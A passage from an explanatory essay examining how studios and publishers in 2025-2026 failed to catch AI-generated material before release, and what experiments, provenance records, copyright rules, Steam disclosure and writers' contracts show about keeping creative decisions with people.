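Studios and publishers can lose customers over poor work, so they should have more reason to check it carefully before release than participants in most of those experiments, who lost nothing by accepting a poor suggestion. Even so, several companies in 2025 and 2026 released work containing AI material, or faults that looked like it, that their own checks had not stopped.

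### The portraits in 1666: Amsterdam

In June 2026, Panache Digital Games, led by *Assassin's Creed* co-creator Patrice Désilets, announced *1666: Amsterdam*, a game about a witch, and released a short free prologue. PC Gamer's *Once again players are right to suspect AI was used* describes how players soon noticed oddities in the pictures, and the studio confirmed that some were AI-generated. In a statement of 9 June, reprinted in Walker (2026), *1666: Amsterdam Developer Fesses Up To Using AI Assets*, the studio said it had "over a dozen" artists, who found that "early versions of assets" had "made their way into" the prologue. The assets included in-game portraits and marketing images.

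According to GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo*, Désilets said at a press event in August that the team had used AI two or three years earlier because it could produce 75 variations of something in seconds. The team didn't retouch some of the results "enough in the pipeline", he said, and eventually "didn't even realize it was AI anymore" because "we were used to seeing it." He apologised and said that real paintings had replaced the generated ones.

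Désilets admitted that people stopped noticing where particular pictures came from. Some later reports said the team had used so much AI that it forgot what was human, but GamesRadar+'s *After AI backlash, Assassin's Creed creator says 1666* suggests that they took his narrower remark out of context. He told the site that the studio had used AI mostly "in conception and pre-production" and had now stopped.

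### How a placeholder becomes final

A placeholder is material that someone means to replace before release. For example, a designer building a merchant's house might hang a generated portrait on the wall to test the lighting. Colleagues know the portrait is temporary, so nobody judges it as a painting. That is sensible at the time, but often nothing in the file records that the portrait must be replaced.

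Over the following months, the team sees the portrait constantly while checking doors, dialogue and lighting, but nobody has the task of deciding whether it is good enough. Someone who joins later sees a finished-looking picture and assumes that a colleague approved it. By the time anyone reviews the whole house, the portrait is part of how the house is supposed to look, and therefore part of the standard the reviewer uses to judge it.

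A crude placeholder interrupts this process. Walker argues that people can immediately spot and replace scratchy human-made stand-ins. A stick figure in a gilt frame looks wrong however often people see it, whereas a generated portrait looks nearly finished from the start. The process also differs from automation complacency because it doesn't require people to trust the image generator, only to stop looking at the picture.

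An invented calculation shows how little repeated viewing can help. Suppose an artist has a 10% chance of questioning the portrait the first time she sees it, and that this chance halves with every further viewing. The chance that she ever questions it is then

1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …) ≈ 0.19, or 19%,

however many times she sees it, and nearly all of that comes from the first four viewings. If the chance stayed at 10% each time, fifty viewings would make a question almost certain. Panache's staff had plenty of opportunities to get used to things. In October, GamesRadar+'s *Assassin's Creed creator says 1666: Amsterdam developers create up to 20 builds a day* quoted Désilets as saying that the studio makes 15 to 20 builds, or working versions of the game, every day. He did not connect this with the AI pictures, and nobody plays every build.

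"Placeholder" may also be the wrong word for some of these pictures. If the problem was too little retouching, the plan may have been to paint over the generated images and keep them. Someone then had to decide when a picture had changed enough, rather than remember to replace it, and familiarity with the picture makes that decision easier to get wrong.

### Reasons to doubt the explanation

The promotional art had nonsensical buttons and mismatched stitching. Aftermath's *1666: Amsterdam, Made By A Team Including 'Over A Dozen Talented And Experienced Artists'* (2026) rejects the explanation that a whole team saw it and forgot to replace it. The calculation gives this objection some support. If twelve artists each had an independent 19% chance of asking about a picture, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one would ask. But artists who have all heard that a picture is temporary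 don't judge it independently, and Désilets said the pictures were added when the team was small.

Familiarity explains the paintings better than the marketing art. A portrait can hang in a virtual corridor for two years without anyone choosing it again, but somebody has to pick the image used to announce the game. Walker suspects that studios leave such material in to see whether they can get away with it, though no public evidence shows whether that happened here.

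In June, the studio said the assets had "made their way" into the prologue, without saying that anyone had put them there. In August, Désilets said "we put it in" in a Eurogamer interview quoted in *This Is Hopefully The Last Time I'm Writing About 1666* (Plunkett, 2026). The later account is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the studio. In neither account did the studio say who approved the art for release, so it isn't clear that any one person was responsible for approving it.

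Aftermath's *Video Game Companies Keep Trying To Bait And Switch Us With AI* argues that replacing AI-assisted assets may not remove the tool's early influence. It quotes the store page of *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*, which says that people "either replaced or refined" these assets. A refined picture can keep the layout that the tool generated.

### A remaster that its owner did not review

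Panache's staff saw their pictures too often, whereas Creative Assembly, the studio behind the *Total War* strategy games, reviewed too little. Mataboo, an outside developer in Warsaw, made *Total War: Shogun 2 – Complete Edition*, an updated version of a 2011 game. It went on sale on 14 October 2026, and Creative Assembly and the publisher, Sega, suspended sales the next day.

Nelva (2026), in *Creative Assembly Takes Responsibility for Total War*, reprints a 23 October statement by Roger Collum, the vice president in charge of the series. Collum wrote that the game had not gone through the studio's usual internal reviews and quality assurance. "We took our eyes off its external development," he admitted, because the studio's teams were busy with their next big projects. He said a small group of senior developers would now help fix the game.

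He did not confirm that the game contained AI art. He wrote that Creative Assembly does not use generative AI to make game assets and demands the same of outside developers, but that the situation with this game "is being investigated." Nelva nevertheless treats the use of AI as established. The Japanese journalist すずきり (2026), in *「外部開発から目を離していた」*, is more careful and reports an allegation that some images, in places such as the in-game encyclopedia, were AI-upscaled. Upscaling software enlarges a picture and fills in detail that the original lacks. If the allegation is true, a person still chose the subject and composition, and the software supplied only the fine detail.

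The worst complaints had little to do with AI; according to すずきり, players gave the game terrible reviews because of poor performance, bugs and incompatibility with existing mods (changes to the game made by players). The case therefore provides little evidence about AI so far. Even if the investigation clears every image, though, there is strong evidence that a review was missing, because Creative Assembly has admitted that it set a rule for its supplier and did not look closely at the result.

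A supplier's assurance that it used no AI doesn't replace checking the work. A headline shown beside すずきり's report is about a trailer for a long-running online game. The trailer showed a six-fingered hand and a medieval knight in trainers. The developer apologised for the suspected AI material, although its supplier had said it used none.

### One word in an advertisement

The AI material in the *Subnautica 2* case was one word in an advertisement. Unknown Worlds, which had told players that it did not use generative AI, posted the advertisement for an update called Tar Trek, and fans objected to the image. On 1 December 2026 the studio confirmed that someone had used AI to add the word "update", according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 Tar Trek ad sparks backlash over AI*. The studio replaced the picture and promised "strict measures", but did not say who had made the change.

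Adding one word to a finished image decides almost nothing about the game, so it hardly counts as a loss of creative judgment. It did break a public promise, and the studio said it had not known. An art director with a firm standard, an hour to look and full power to reject the picture could still have approved it, because a well-made word looks the same whether a person or a tool drew it, so the reviewer needed to know how the file was made.

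### When people make the mistakes

Level-5, the Japanese studio behind *Professor Layton* and *Yo-kai Watch*, showed new trailers in an online presentation on 10 September 2026. Viewers found strange details in the backgrounds and blamed AI. Two days later the chief executive, Akihiro Hino, admitted that the studio had used generative AI to make the presentation more "spectacular", according to GamesRadar+'s *I deeply apologize*.

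The studio then went through the suspicious details one by one and attributed many of them to people. 3DM's *LEVEL5就发布会使用生成式AI致歉 承诺不再直接用于对外影像* (2026) gives a full summary in Chinese. A designer had drawn the odd electrical wires by simplifying real ones. Some other details were deliberate omissions. Others were mistakes, and the studio planned to correct a vending machine, a rain pipe and a bicycle's brake lever. A boy's face differed between two videos because one had an earlier deadline and used an older model of the character. Parker (2026), in *Level-5 Promises To Fix Yo-Kai Watch 2 And Professor Layton Presentation*, also attributes the faulty artwork to the rush.

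The company was accused of using AI, so blaming tired artists was convenient, and no outsider has checked the files. But the explanation is plausible because people often draw things wrongly. In June, Kotaku, which published Walker's article, reported that the company behind *Warhammer 40,000* had blamed a soldier's extra finger on sloppy work. Players of another game, *Luminary*, mistook the voice of the developer's wife for AI.

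Some invented numbers show how weak a clue a visible fault is. Suppose that AI produced 30% of the pictures in a set of trailers, that 40% of those have a visible fault, and that 20% of the hurried human pictures do too. The share of faulty pictures that came from AI is then

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 46%.

A fault in a picture makes it more likely that AI was used, but people made more than half of the faulty pictures. A reviewer can and should reject a drawing of a vending machine that makes no sense, even without knowing who drew it. Accusing someone of using AI requires more evidence than a fault, such as layered files, an admission or a tool's own words in the text.

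Level-5 recognised that it had caused part of this suspicion and apologised for "careless use of AI", as translated by Zotomayor (2026) in *Level-5 says some suspected AI oddities from trailers were actually human errors*. The company promised corrected trailers and said it would no longer put AI output directly into videos for players.

### Chatbot replies and books that don't exist

A chatbot's reply left in a published novel is much stronger evidence of AI use than a visual flaw such as a crooked drainpipe. In 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a self-published fantasy romance, found a note saying that the passage had been rewritten to sound more like another novelist, whom it named. *Dark Obsession*, also a romance, contained an offer of an "enhanced version" with more humour. These sentences prove that a chatbot reworked a passage and that nobody removed its reply before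 publication, but they don't show how much of the rest it wrote. A self-published author may also be the only person who checks the final file.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelancer had compiled the list with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and told 404 Media that he had not checked it. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section containing the list.

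Lack of time is a poor excuse, since looking up 15 titles at a minute each takes 15 minutes. The freelancer, the syndicate and the two newspapers could all have done it, but each buyer could assume that the seller already had.

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one after readers alleged that AI had written parts of it. The author told *The New York Times* that she had not used AI herself, but that an acquaintance had used it when editing an earlier, self-published version. Hachette's decision doesn't prove who or what wrote which pages. If the author's account is right, the AI text was in the manuscript before Hachette bought it, and Hachette's editors reviewed it without knowing its history.

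### Habit, suppliers, time and responsibility

| Work | AI material | Who made it | Who should have checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1666* prologue | Admitted: portraits, marketing art | Panache's team | Panache; no person named | Studio replaced the art and says it stopped using AI |
| *Shogun 2* remaster | Alleged: upscaled images | Mataboo | Creative Assembly and Sega | Sales suspended; investigation |
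| *Subnautica 2* advertisement | Admitted: one word | Not disclosed | Unknown Worlds | New image |
| Level-5 trailers | Admitted in some footage; denied for many background faults | Level-5 | Level-5 | Corrected trailers; limits on AI in videos |
| Newspaper reading list | Admitted: ten invented books | A freelancer | The freelancer, King Features and both newspapers | Newspapers disowned the list |
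| *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* | Visible in the text: a chatbot's reply | The author, with a chatbot | The author | A later edition without the reply |
| *Shy Girl* | Alleged by readers; author blames an editor | Disputed | Hachette | Publisher cancelled or withdrew both editions |

These reviews failed for different reasons. Panache's founder says its staff's standards slipped through habit. Creative Assembly had people who could judge the supplier's work but did not have them inspect it. Level-5 says its artists ran short of time, and each newspaper relied on someone else to check. More time would probably have helped Level-5, but it would have done little for Panache, whose staff had already had years to look at the portraits.

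The causes can also occur together. Creative Assembly neglected its supplier because its teams were busy, so lack of time contributed there too. Only Panache's case clearly resembles oversight erosion, the gradual weakening of a review that formally continues. The *Sun-Times* may never have had a real check on the section.

### What the cases leave out

Players or readers reported the AI material in every case in the table. This doesn't show that outsiders check better than studios do, because no website reports it when an art director finds a generated portrait and has it repainted. Nobody has counted these successes, so the share of reviews that fail can't be estimated from these cases. Seven failures would be alarming among a hundred reviewed works, but among a hundred thousand they would suggest that most reviewers do their job.

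Public cases are also skewed towards faults that outsiders can see. Thousands of players will check a popular game's portraits for odd buttons, but few will notice that a dull premise came from a chatbot, and hardly anyone can inspect the code. A collection of public cases is therefore least likely to include the creative decisions that matter most.

The companies' explanations should be read with the same caution, since each one limits the damage to the company. Calling the material a forgotten placeholder implies that nobody meant to deceive, pointing to an outside developer spreads the blame, and citing human error counters the accusation of using AI. Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Collum gained little by admitting that his studio had not reviewed a game with its name on it, and Désilets could have said only that "some slip" without adding that his team no longer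 noticed the AI.

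## Measures meant to keep decisions with people

After failures like these, companies replaced pictures, wrote stricter rules and promised closer checks. These measures keep creative judgment with people only if they change who decides, and many only record or declare who decided. The best evidence comes from experiments on working methods, because researchers could assign some people to use a method and others to work without it.

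### Working alone first

People are often advised to think before opening the tool. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to save at least three ideas of their own. Those who started alone wrote lists that overlapped less with the model's ideas (0.65 against 0.90 on the researchers' measure) and felt more ownership of the result (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). They also took longer, about 711 seconds compared with 575.

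Some of the lower overlap was built into the task, since three unaided ideas make up more than half of an average list of 5.6. The experiment shows that the order of work changes where ideas come from. Nobody rated the ideas, so it doesn't show whether they get better.

A larger experiment seems to point the other way. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three students to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best, and 10 checking the result. Some could use a language model only while collecting ideas, some only while selecting, some throughout and some never. Four raters who didn't know which teams had used AI scored the proposals. Teams with early access averaged 4.88, teams with late access 4.52 and teams without AI 4.39.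 The difference between early and late access was statistically significant in the test the researchers had planned in advance, but not after the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons.

The teams with late access followed the usual advice and worked without AI for the first 15 minutes. Only 11% of their early ideas reached the final submission, compared with 32% in teams that never had AI, and 5% of the text they submitted matched anything they had written before they got the tool. They were instructed to choose among their own ideas, but they used 29% of their requests to ask for new ones.

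Early access didn't leave every decision with people either. Teams with early access chose from about 20 written ideas, roughly 19 of them from the model, and the number of ideas they wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3. They selected properly but proposed very little. Getting people to do both requires a further rule, for example that a late suggestion must be judged better than the ideas already chosen before it can replace one. Huang and colleagues proposed such a comparison but did not test it.

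The students had had their ideas for fifteen minutes and knew that the number of proposals would count a little. A novelist who has worked on a premise for a year would probably not drop it so easily.

Working without a chatbot is also a greater disadvantage when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city councillors who had to read seven documents and decide whether to accept a polluter's offer. Their essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources. With ten minutes, people who had a chatbot at the start scored 3.80, compared with 2.75 for those who never had one. With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot tended to score higher than those who used it from the start. They also remembered more of the documents.

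This was a reasoning task rather than a creative one, but it resembles checking a cover against a manuscript. The advice to start without the tool works best if somebody also extends the deadline, because a painter with two hours for a drawing may lose quality by following it.

### Which job to give the person

Companies that automate most of a process often keep a person as the reviewer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested whether reviewing is the best role for a person. They had short stories planned, written, and then reviewed and revised twice. People filled every role for some stories, GPT-4 Turbo filled every role for others, and for the rest a person took one role and the model took the others. The study covered 427 versions of stories and 333 contributors.

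Stories made entirely by AI scored higher for creativity than those made entirely by people (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7) but were much more alike. A human planner made the stories more varied without lowering their creativity scores, and the added variety remained through all the later AI stages. Human reviewers added much less variety, even though each chain used them twice and a planner only once. Human revisers also increased variety, but their stories scored lower for creativity.

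The reviewers in this experiment could only give advice, which the model then carried out. They could not reject the story, so they lacked one of the four conditions for real selection. An art director who can send a picture back might achieve more, but the result is still a warning to any studio that lets a tool propose the idea and hires a person to comment on it.

### Making people give a reason

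In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) studied the effect of requiring students to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four contained planted flaws, such as an invented theory or an irrelevant data source. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason each time.

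Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted just as many of the sound ones, so the requirement made them more discriminating, not just more suspicious. This is good evidence that the requirement changed who decides, because the students turned down advice they would otherwise have followed.

Writing reasons took time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to 297, or 22 extra seconds per suggestion. For the salt novel's 400 promotional pictures, that would add nearly two and a half hours. Many reasons were also superficial. Students accepted flawed advice with remarks like "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase under every flawed suggestion they rejected. Requiring students to decide item by item made little difference without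 the written reason. In that group, 31% still accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32% in a third group that could accept them all with one click.

The planted flaws were objective errors, so the method suits checks of fact and consistency, such as counting the fingers on a hand. It is unknown whether it would help an art director notice that a picture is dull.

Other measures that prompt people to think have worked less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group did neither.

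The paper's abstract reports that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In the results, though, it reliably outperformed only the other question, not the control group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct verdict were lower with the assumptions question than with no question. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the pair produced no reliable improvement. A studio that chose its review procedure by how useful staff found it could easily pick one that does not reliably improve their judgment.

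Another method makes people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which this kind of interruption reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, but also a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed. For a cover, the equivalent would be writing down what the picture must do before opening the options. Rereading the brief would do part of this.

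### Warnings, limits and pay

Reading a warning takes less effort than writing a reason. For one group of teams, Huang and colleagues added a note to every AI answer saying that it might be wrong and that the team should discuss it. The share of submitted sentences that closely matched the model's text fell from 65% to 47%, with no detectable change in quality. The experiment doesn't show that people made better choices.

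Limiting access to the model may have a similar effect. In the small study *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), essays by people with limited access resembled the model's output less than those by people with unlimited access (similarity scores of 0.444 and 0.552). There seem to be no experiments on whether painters working to a deadline still keep generative tools out of the parts of their work they reserve for themselves.

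Employers and clients can also change what they pay for. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports two trials, one with 200 people writing stories and one with 400 writing product pitches. People who could earn a bonus for originality kept using the tool but copied less AI text word for word than those paid for technical quality. Their pitches were clearly more varied, but the difference for stories could be due to chance. Story writers paid for originality spent up to 50% longer on their prompts without a matching gain, so their own editing probably produced much of the variety. Paying the same for three drawings a day as for one a week encourages nearly the opposite behaviour.

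### Records that can stop a placeholder

People can use records to stop a file from being used, though records won't improve anyone's taste. An asset label is a note attached to a picture, sound or model that gives its origin and status. An edit history lists who changed the file and when. A provenance log joins these into a chain from the first source to the finished work, including any prompts and generated layers. Some image software can also attach a signed record called Content Credentials, though exporting the picture again or taking a screenshot may remove it.

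A studio could use such records to catch a forgotten portrait before release.

| Field | Entry for a generated portrait | What the release check does |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Image generator, with prompt and date | Sends the file to the art director |
| Status | Placeholder | Stops the build |
| Made from | Any earlier file it copies or paints over | Passes the earlier file's origin on to the new one |
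| Owner | The artist who must replace it | Sends that person a reminder |
| Approved by | Empty | Stops the build |

The third field matters because people crop, recolour and paint over pictures. Without it, a retouched portrait looks like a new file with no history. That would have been a weakness at Panache, where the founder's explanation was that there had been too little retouching.

The check also needs a sensible default for unlabeled files. Suppose a game has 10,000 assets, 300 of them placeholders, and staff forget to label 5% of those. If the software stops only files marked "placeholder", 15 placeholders get through. If it stops every file that lacks an approval, it catches all 15, but someone must then approve 9,700 finished files. A tired producer may approve all the unlabeled files at once, including the 15 placeholders.

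This kind of record changes who decides only in that a file can no longer ship without anyone having thought about it. Meng and colleagues suggest building records of origin into painting software, but no one seems to have tested whether such records make people review more carefully.

A log can sometimes prove that a review was too quick. If one person approved 400 pictures in four minutes, they spent an average of 0.6 seconds on each. But a long viewing time in the log doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the picture, because the art director may have been away while it stayed open for twelve minutes.

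Logs are better at showing how work moved through a team. Huang and colleagues traced 8,603 pieces of AI output through their teams' files. With late access to AI, 9.6% of the pieces entered the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% with early access. One member had added them, and the other two may never have seen them. A studio could check its own logs for the same pattern, although posting something in a chat doesn't mean anyone read it.

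### What the US Copyright Office counts as authorship

Records of human choices also matter in law. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, which deals with whether a work can be copyrighted. The Office concluded that existing law is adequate. That law protects what a human author expressed, even in a work that includes AI material, but doesn't protect purely generated material. The Office decides case by case how much a person contributed.

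The Office concluded that, with the tools then generally available, **prompts** alone didn't give a person enough control over the result. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. The report's example is a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe reading a newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, or mention the human hand that holds the newspaper in the picture. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't change the conclusion, because the person still has to wait and see what the system produces.

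A person's selection and arrangement of material can qualify for copyright protection if they are creative, as in a comic book that sets generated pictures in a chosen order beside human text. The protection covers the combination, not the individual pictures. Choosing one output from many that the person did not control is not enough. Changes to generated material can also qualify if they are creative in themselves. If an artist feeds in her own drawing and it remains visible in the output, she keeps her rights in that part.

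### Thirty-five pieces of cheese

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the image software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture of a face made of fractured, glass-like pieces, with spaghetti for hair and a slice of melted cheese on top. The Copyright Office first refused to register it, but did so on 30 January 2025, after Invoke explained the process and supplied a time-lapse video.

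Keirsey started with a generated image and edited it by inpainting. He marked an area, described what should go there, had the software generate candidates for that area alone, and kept one or tried again. He did this about 35 times, each time working on the image his earlier choices had produced. The copyright registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material. Someone else could probably reuse a single generated noodle from the image, but not the whole composition.

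A picture depends far more on a person's choices when they select each area separately than when they choose one finished image. In a hypothetical example, someone picking from four complete pictures can get four results, but someone picking from four candidates in each of 35 areas can get 4³⁵, or about 10²¹, different pictures.

Later rulings have confirmed that copyright requires a human author but have not settled how much that person must do. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026. Jason Allen raised the unsettled question in a lawsuit he filed in 2024. He says he used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and the Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the generated parts.

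None of this tests whether anyone reviewed the work carefully. If the art director of the salt novel rejects 399 generated covers for excellent reasons and approves the last one unchanged, that is careful oversight, but it probably creates no copyright in the picture. If a hurried illustrator repaints the woman's hand and adds the finger she is supposed to lack, copyright can protect the repainted hand, including the mistaken finger, as long as the repainting is creative enough.

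The legal test could still affect who decides, because it gives a publisher a financial reason to have a person rework a picture that competitors could otherwise copy. There seems to be no study of whether publishers have done this.

### What Steam asks developers to disclose

Since 2024, Steam, the largest store for computer games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI, and it shows their statements on the games' pages. Its owner, Valve, distinguishes material made with AI during development from material that a tool generates while the game is running. For the second kind, developers must also describe the guardrails that keep the tool from producing illegal content.

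Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers must now disclose ready-made AI material only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". The form is not aimed at tools that only make the work more efficient. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* takes this to mean that a developer who used an image generator to find ideas for concept art need not mention it.

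Under that reading, the rule covers the generated portraits in *1666: Amsterdam* but not the early concept work that Larian has given up. It misses the stage where a tool can most influence a game without leaving a file. That omission is reasonable if the aim is to tell customers what they are buying, but the rule gives nobody inside the studio more say.

There is little evidence on how well developers comply with Steam's AI disclosure rule. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI use, against about 1,000 in all of 2024. Ternar and colleagues put the share at 7% or more of all games on Steam. If both figures are right, Steam holds about 114,000 games (8,000 / 0.07), which suggests that the 8,000 come from the whole catalogue rather than from six months of releases. According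 to both sources, the true number of games made with AI is probably higher, because Valve relies on developers to disclose their own use. 80 Level suspects that Valve never enforced the rule for material used only during development, but offers no evidence. Valve doesn't seem to have published any count of checks or penalties.

### Writers' contracts and human authorship labels

Unlike a disclosure form, a contract can give someone the right to refuse to use AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won this right in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios. A company could not require a writer to use AI software, but a writer could choose to use it if the company agreed. The company had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated, and it could not treat AI text as source material, which would have reduced the writer's credit and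 pay.

The first of these terms changes who decides. The brand writer whose agency made her generate text before editing it had no such protection. The duty to disclose also helps, because a writer who knows an outline came from a chatbot can question its premise as well as its dialogue. But the agreement still allowed writers to accept weak suggestions and companies to prefer writers who work faster.

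The 2023 agreement ran until 1 May 2026, so a writer's rights today depend on which of its terms the next agreement kept. The Guild can take disputes to arbitration, but there seem to be no published decisions on the AI terms. That could mean companies follow the terms, or that writers don't complain because they want to be hired again.

Novelists usually have no union contract of this kind, but some can use a label. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. To use it, an author declares that a person wrote the book and signs a licence, which permits minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar. Because the mark concerns the text, a buyer can learn little from it about how carefully the author revised the book.

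The Guild's mark might still change behaviour if authors who want it avoid using a chatbot. No published study seems to have tested this, and there is no public count of audits or withdrawn marks. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, so a false declaration is most likely to come to light when a reader finds something the author missed, as happened with the chatbot's note in *Darkhollow Academy*.
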